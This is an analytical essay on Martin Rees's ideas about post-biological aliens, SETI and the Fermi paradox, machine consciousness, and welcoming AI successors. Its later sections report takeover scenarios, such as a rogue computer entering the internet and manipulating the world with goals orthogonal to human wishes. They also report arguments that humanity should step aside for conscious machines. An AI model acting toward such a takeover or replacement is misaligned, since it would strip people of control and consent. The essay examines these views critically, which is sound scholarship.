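In Scientific American, Rees and Livio conjectured that anything SETI might find would not be organic, would not have stayed on the surface of the planet where its biological ancestors lived, and would have motives we could not fathom. The timing argument leads to the first conjecture, and the second follows if electronic minds need neither air nor water. The third should make Rees wary of predicting how such minds would behave.

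He also doubts that we would receive a message we could decode. A signal would more likely be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of a machine far beyond our understanding. Aliens might be sending messages that we fail to recognise as artificial, because well-compressed signals look like noise. Vidal and colleagues agree, and add that the more secure a channel is, the more its traffic resembles noise.

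This is a good reason to expect little from eavesdropping, but it doesn't apply to a beacon, whose builders would want strangers to notice it. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, thinks SETI is most likely to succeed if such beacons exist. A radio signal at a single frequency carries almost no information, but it would stand out clearly from anything natural. Rees wrote in *Breakthrough Listen* that a clearly artificial signal would be momentous even if nobody could decode it, because it would show that intelligence had emerged elsewhere.

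In The Conversation, Rees pointed out that the word "civilisation" might not fit the sender, because it suggests a society of individuals, whereas an alien intelligence could be a single integrated mind. De Visscher imagines such a mind growing when two artificial intelligences meet, each wants what the other knows, and they merge. But light-speed delays, already a handicap for a planet-sized computer, would make it hard to call a mind a thousand light years across "single".

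Because he is so unsure what is out there, Rees wants astronomers to search widely. He would have them search in visible light and X-rays as well as radio, and look for Dyson spheres, structures built around a star to capture its energy. He would also check the atmospheres of distant planets for chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that nature does not make, and look for tiny probes in our own solar system. The search for chlorofluorocarbons suits his conjectures less well than some of the others, because the gases would point to someone who lives on a planet, or is warming one up to live on, and that sounds more like the organic aliens he does not expect us to find.

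### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch in 1950, "Where is everybody?" The question has become more pressing since, because a civilisation would have had plenty of time to cross the Galaxy. According to Vidal and colleagues, one that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They stress that a single expanding civilisation could fill it. The physicist Frank Tipler concluded that there are no other civilisations and that SETI should stop.

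Rees and Livio argued that civilisations that live for billions of years do not really make the Fermi paradox worse. We imagine aliens as expansionist and aggressive, they said, because natural selection rewarded those traits in our ancestors. Natural selection would not have shaped designed minds, which could spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

In his review, *On the Future by Rees*, Hanson doubted that much life is "hiding but inactive". He argued that living things gain a competitive advantage by using energy and building structures, and that matter used this way should look noticeably different from dead matter. This is a good objection, because selection does not need genes. If some designed minds copy themselves and spread while others stay at home and think, the first kind will eventually outnumber the second.

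Rees's own change to the Drake equation makes his answer harder to sustain. Suppose each of *n* electronic civilisations has an independent chance *e* of becoming expansionist. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each of the 100,000 electronic civilisations in the earlier illustration has only a one in 10,000 chance of not staying quiet, the probability that all of them stay quiet is about one in 22,000. That probability would reach 37 percent only if each civilisation's chance fell to one in 100,000.

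Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They proposed that humans appeared early in cosmic history because "loud" civilisations will later fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers. On their estimates, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, but we may not meet one for 200 million years or more. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, we can expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become loud. That figure depends on their explanation of why humans are early, which is a conjecture.

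This calculation would not count against Rees if all the civilisations had the same reason to stay quiet, since their choices would then not be independent. In 2006, Ćirković and Bradbury suggested a physical reason in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. Building on Dick, they assumed that advanced civilisations care most about processing information and so would no longer have a reason to occupy territory. Because computing takes less energy in the cold, they expected such civilisations to move towards the outer Galaxy, where starlight is weaker. A law of physics would influence every civilisation, unlike a contemplative temperament. But using less energy for each computation gives a civilisation no reason to limit how much it computes, since at any given temperature twice the energy still allows twice the computing.

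De Visscher suggests another common cause for the silence. Artificial intelligences would merge into one network, which would have no rogue members and would consider detectable emissions a waste of resources. But his simulation was meant to count *detectable* intelligences, so this answer to the Fermi paradox undermines his own results.

Rees allows that aliens may not be quiet. In The Conversation he wrote that they "could be expansionist", and that most people who have thought about the matter seem to expect this. He admitted that we can't tell whether the silence means that no aliens exist or that they prefer to be silent. If electronic minds are loud, a detection would very probably be of machines, as Rees argues, but it is hard to explain why astronomers haven't already made one. Quiet minds would explain the silence, but SETI would be less likely to find them than a noisy organic species.

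### What astronomers have searched

Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 searches since 1960, with no confirmed detection. Most looked for radio signals within a very narrow band of frequencies.

Margot's group at UCLA ran one of the more thorough searches. Over ten years, it pointed the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope at fields containing 70,857 known stars and picked up more than 100 million candidate signals, all of them from human technology. Margot concludes with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have a transmitter that the search could detect.

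That limit applies only to transmitters over 2,000 times as powerful as the old Arecibo planetary radar, within one range of radio frequencies, that point at Earth all the time. If they pointed at us for a thousandth of the time, the same calculation would give a limit of about 6 stars in every 100. The 100,000 electronic civilisations in the illustration, spread among perhaps 100 billion stars, would be one per million stars. Even if all of them beamed signals at us constantly, a search of 70,857 stars would find, on average, 0.07 of them.

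Software has also limited earlier searches. When Margot added 10,000 artificial signals to his data, his programs recovered 94 percent of them. A simulation of another widely used method recovered between 6 and 25 percent, depending on how fast the signal's frequency drifted. Such searches are also short of money. NASA spent only 0.0007 percent of its budget on them between 1994 and 2024.

Rees has compared the early searches to analysing one glass of seawater and declaring the oceans lifeless. Hanson replied that a glass of seawater is full of life. Croft (2026), in *The Robots are Coming*, an account of Breakthrough Listen's use of AI, sees hope in this, since the life is visible only under a microscope and old recordings may hold signals that nobody has noticed. A machine-learning search of data on 820 stars found eight candidates in recordings that astronomers had already examined, but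 none reappeared in follow-up observations.

Even if signals have reached Earth unnoticed, a discovery is not necessarily close. Grimaldi calculated how many must have been missed in the past 65 years to give a 95 percent chance of detecting one today. For long-lived sources within about 1,000 light years, the number is around 10,000, or about one every two days, which is hard to believe. It falls below one a year only if the search extends to 12,000 light years or more. His calculation covers only emissions that reach Earth, so it doesn't apply to minds that emit almost nothing.

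Searches for waste heat are a better test of Rees's idea because they don't depend on aliens sending messages or living on planets. Croft reports that recent surveys compared the visible and infrared light of stars and found a handful that are brighter in the infrared than expected. Astronomers are now checking whether dust or background objects account for the excess. These surveys could reveal a Dyson sphere, but not the minds that Rees imagines hibernating in the cold, far from any star.

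## Whether the successor would be welcome, and how this fits his worries about AI

Whether or not astronomers ever find machine minds elsewhere, people may build some on Earth. Rees thinks whether that would be good depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave as if conscious but have no inner experience, he thinks the post-human future looks bleak. But he thinks we should welcome their dominance if they are conscious.

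### From a question to an answer

His wording grew firmer over five years. In his 2018 book, he asked about conscious machines, "why should we not welcome the prospect of their future hegemony?", which Hanson quotes in *On the Future by Rees*. In 2023, he and Livio wrote in Scientific American that we "surely" should. They also rejected the idea that whether machines can be conscious is a quibble about words, like asking whether submarines swim. They left open whether consciousness needs a wet, organic brain or emerges in any sufficiently complex network.

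A stronger version appeared on 1 August 2025 as the title of an interview on Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025). According to the show's summary, the true tragedy would be to squander the chance of a more diverse and potent future, not to lose our species. The title and summary are the show's wording, not quotations from Rees. A person could be glad that machines run most of the galaxy and still refuse to make way for them on Earth, so the sentence Rees published in 2023 is a safer guide to his view.

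Knowledge is part of what Rees hopes for. In an interview of about 2018 with the science writer John Horgan, *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, he recalled saying in his first BBC radio talk, as a graduate student, that some discoveries might have to await "a species more intelligent than ourselves". In another interview, excerpted in The Marginalian (2017), he hoped that our successors would understand the world better than we do. A successor without consciousness could presumably write down the right equations, but it would not have the experience of understanding them.

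Consciousness alone is a weak condition for welcoming a successor, though, since torturers are conscious too. If machines have experiences, their lives matter, but they might still be miserable or treat people cruelly. A galaxy full of suffering minds would be worse than one full of machines that feel nothing.

### Could behaviour settle it?

In his 2015 Edge essay, Rees imagined robots that observe and interpret their surroundings as well as we do. He wrote that we would have "no more reason to disparage them as zombies" than to think of other people that way. The argument has some force because nobody can observe another person's experience. We infer it largely from what people say and do, and it seems unfair to refuse a robot the same inference.

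But a zombie, by definition, behaves as a conscious being would. Probability theory shows how much trouble this causes:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(behaviour if conscious) ÷ P(behaviour if not)

For a perfect zombie the last two terms are equal, so the evidence changes nothing. Actual machines may be imperfect zombies, in which case their behaviour can provide some evidence. Suppose we start at even odds, and a conscious machine would describe its feelings convincingly 90 percent of the time. If an unconscious machine would do so only 10 percent of the time, a convincing description raises the chance of consciousness to 90 percent. If the unconscious machine has learned from a great deal of human writing about feelings and would do so 80 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

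We have more than behaviour to go on when we judge that other people are conscious. They share our kind of brain and our evolutionary history, and each of us knows from one case, our own, that such a brain comes with conscious experience. A robot has neither that kind of brain nor that history. It might still be conscious, but Rees was wrong to treat the case for its consciousness as equal to the case for another person's.

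Elsewhere, Rees has been more suspicious of behaviour as evidence of understanding. Premier Christian News quotes him as saying that a language machine has no concept of the things behind its words and "just knows how to string together words". He also feared that such machines' outward behaviour would deceive people. The systems he had in mind could write about a paragraph of normal-looking English, so the remark is a poor guide to what he would say of current ones. He could reconcile it with the 2015 essay by arguing that senses make the difference, since the robots he imagined there could see the world as well as talk about it, but a machine with cameras could still lack consciousness.

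A proper answer would need a theory of which physical processes produce experience. When Horgan asked about the difficulty of explaining consciousness, Rees replied that the solution might come within decades or centuries, or might have to wait for post-human intelligence. The last possibility is awkward for him, because only the successors could then find out whether they deserved a welcome, and people would have to decide without knowing.

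On Rees's timescales, people have time to wait for better evidence. A thousand-year delay would use up one six-millionth of the Sun's remaining life, so if lost time were the only drawback, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in six million. But a catastrophe could end everything during the wait. If that risk were 1 percent per century, the chance of losing the whole future within ten centuries would be almost 10 percent. How long people should wait therefore depends on the dangers that Rees has been warning about since 2003.

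### What he fears

Rees's best-known warning is that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation on Earth ..." to 2100. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quotes it from *Our Final Century*, published in America as *Our Final Hour*. The podcast summary at CSER was too grim because it applied these odds to the survival of the human species rather than of civilisation.

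In the book, Rees discussed AI alongside other dangers, including nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and the remote possibility that a particle accelerator might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could engulf the Earth. He worried more about biological threats than nuclear ones. He saw a 50 percent chance that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later bet him $200 against it. Hanson called the estimate "crazy huge". The Covid pandemic would prove Rees right only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has established.

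Rees described a machine takeover most directly in his 2015 Edge essay. A "hyper-computer" with a mind of its own might get into the internet and the devices connected to it, and so manipulate the rest of the world. He wrote that its goals might be "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", which means unrelated to them rather than opposed, so it could do great damage without hostility. He added that it might treat people as an encumbrance.

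More recently he has played this danger down. On the podcast Keen On America he was "very skeptical" about AI takeover and more concerned about engineered pathogens and the failure of global networks. The conversation took place in October 2024 or later, since the episode notes call the previous day's guest, Geoffrey Hinton, the 2024 physics laureate. Rees thought society could collapse within "two or three days" if the electricity grid or the internet failed, through malfunction or attack. He said the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps higher than ever.

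Neither concern was new. *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (Rees, 2015) had warned that cities without electricity would be paralysed, and that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if supply chains broke. Rees told Horgan that building an atomic bomb takes large, specialised facilities, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has innocent purposes. That makes a dangerous laboratory much harder to find. Even an AI with no desires of its own could worsen both dangers if people relied on it to run the networks or used it to design a virus.

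Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* despite his scepticism about takeover. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported on the statement on 30 May 2023. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the signatories include Rees, listed as a Cambridge physics professor, and the centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Signing was consistent with thinking a takeover unlikely, because even a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the loss of later generations.

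The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, released a more demanding statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, does not name Rees among the notable signatories, but lists only a few dozen people. Almost 65,000 had signed by the time of one of the institute's newsletters, so it is unclear whether Rees signed.

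### Fitting the hope to the fear

The simplest way to reconcile the two sides is by date, since Rees worries about the next 10 or 20 years and expects machines to overtake people in one or two centuries. But he doesn't keep the two periods separate. In 2022 he told the New Statesman's Harry Lambert, in *This could be our last century on Earth*, that this century may be the one "where we as humans destroy ourselves", and also the one in which humans seem likely to start turning into "electronic entities".

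An AI takeover would also be a handover to machines, but an early and unwanted one. Yetman reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, said in 2026 that there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Rees would presumably put the chance much lower. But anyone who thinks this is possible has to accept that the event he fears and the one he would welcome might happen together.

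Rees's article of April 2003 offers a better reconciliation. He wrote that the next few generations could jeopardise life's potential, "foreclosing its human and posthuman future". On this view, he fears a catastrophe partly because it could prevent the post-human future he hopes for, so a co-founder of a centre on existential risk has good reason to care about post-humans. This explanation works well for the dangers he now puts first, but less well for AI, as the table shows.

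| Event | Effect on people | Effect on the post-human future |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | extinction | it never begins |
| Networks fail and civilisation collapses | many deaths, some survivors | it begins late or never |
| Zombie machines take over | loss of control, perhaps extinction | it begins, but Rees would call it bleak |
| Conscious machines with unrelated goals take over | loss of control, perhaps extinction | it begins, and meets his condition |

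The rogue computer of the 2015 essay might well be conscious. If so, it would meet the condition that Rees set in 2023, even while treating humanity as an encumbrance. He would surely object to such a takeover because it would kill or subjugate people who had not agreed to it. His stated condition leaves out this objection, which doesn't depend on the length of the future or on what machines experience.

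Third, Rees looks to regulation. In 2017 he expected people on Earth to want limits on redesigning themselves, "on grounds of ethics and prudence". In the 2015 Edge essay he agreed with those who think AI already needs guidelines for responsible innovation. So he can welcome machine successors and still object to developing them recklessly.

This is a coherent wish, but Rees gives reasons to doubt it will come true. He told Horgan that nobody can enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, any more than they can enforce drug laws or tax laws, and that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere". If that is true of work in small laboratories, it is at least partly true of software, which people can copy and send anywhere. The largest AI systems may be easier to control because training them takes data centres full of specialised chips, much as building an atomic bomb takes large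 industrial facilities.

In his 2024 speech, Rees came close to requiring the successors to be benevolent as well as conscious. Adding that requirement might not repair his condition, because he expects the motives of electronic aliens to be unfathomable. If the same is true of our own successors, it is hard to see how people could vouch for their benevolence.

He might reply that people need only judge the early machines, which they can still test, and could then trust those machines to design good successors in turn. Trust of this kind wears out quickly. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing its good intentions on intact, the chance that they survived 100 generations would be

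0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

Rees expects designed evolution to run for billions of years, so a hundred generations would be only the start. Better machines might correct the mistakes of earlier ones, if they still wanted to, and the odds would then take much longer to fall.

### Should machines replace people?

Hanson objected to the passage on zombies because many people disagree "pretty strongly" with welcoming machine dominance, and he thought Rees should have engaged them with arguments. Hanson added that he might not be one of them himself. In a comment under *On the Future by Rees*, a reader argued against welcoming machine dominance on the grounds that we are humans and we like humans. If machines better than us become too common, the reader wrote, there may be no room left for us, so we should keep them weak enough to serve us.

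Rees takes for granted that experience has the same value whoever has it, so that a preference for our own kind needs to be justified. Many people would deny this. Parents do not give up their child's place in the world because a cleverer child could use it better, and few of us think they should. Someone who feels the same loyalty to humanity can agree that conscious machines matter and still not want them in charge. Rees could reply that people once used loyalty to their own group to excuse indifference to foreigners, but he has not made that argument.

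In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) attacks the idea of replacing people with digital beings, without naming Rees. Torres calls the idea "pro-extinctionism" and objects that its supporters say they oppose human extinction but often count post-humans as human. Torres therefore separates *terminal* extinction, in which our species dies out, from *final* extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who fears only final extinction can claim to oppose human extinction while being content for every human to disappear.

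Rees does not use the verbal trick. He wrote of human *and* post-human futures in 2003, and he told Lambert that whoever watches the Sun die will be "as different from us as we are from a bug". He also does not call for extinction, since dominant machines might leave people alone. But Torres's argument applies to him in another way. In 2015 Rees offered a more optimistic alternative to the rogue computer, in which humans merge with machines and so become the successors. Torres replies to such hopes that a copied mind would not be the same person, because if there were two copies and one died, you would be both alive and dead. Rees had raised a similar doubt with Lambert, asking of several electronic clones, "which one is going to be you?" If both are right, people who upload themselves would die after making their successors rather than join them.

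Torres spends more of the article exposing the view than showing why a slow and voluntary replacement would be wrong. If people freely chose over many generations to have fewer children, and conscious machines took their place, nobody would have to suffer or die early. The remaining issue is consent, which Rees's condition does not address. Hardin reports a poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current, largely unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its poll calls for some caution, but the results give little sign that the public would accept being replaced.

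Those who favour a successor often ask more of it than Rees does. Faggella, whom Torres quotes at length, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so much more capable and more morally valuable than all of humanity that we would gladly prefer its rule to our own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other, stay aware of the world and have fun. So a person can accept a successor in principle and still dread the ones that companies are likely to build. Rees could hold both views if he asked more of a successor. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now thinks that starting up machine intelligence, as a small program starts a computer, could count as success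 for humanity, though he still warns of the risks.

The philosopher Derek Shiller takes the most extreme position among those Torres quotes. He argues that resources are finite, and that at some point the resources that keep humans alive could give artificial creatures better lives. He concludes that we should then choose artificial children over natural ones and engineer our own extinction. The argument assumes that creatures who don't yet exist have as strong a claim as people who do, and that there isn't enough for both. Rees's picture of the future undermines the second assumption. His machines would live mostly in deep space, where nearly all the Sun's light goes, so they could leave the whole planet to people and lose almost nothing, if they cared enough to do so.
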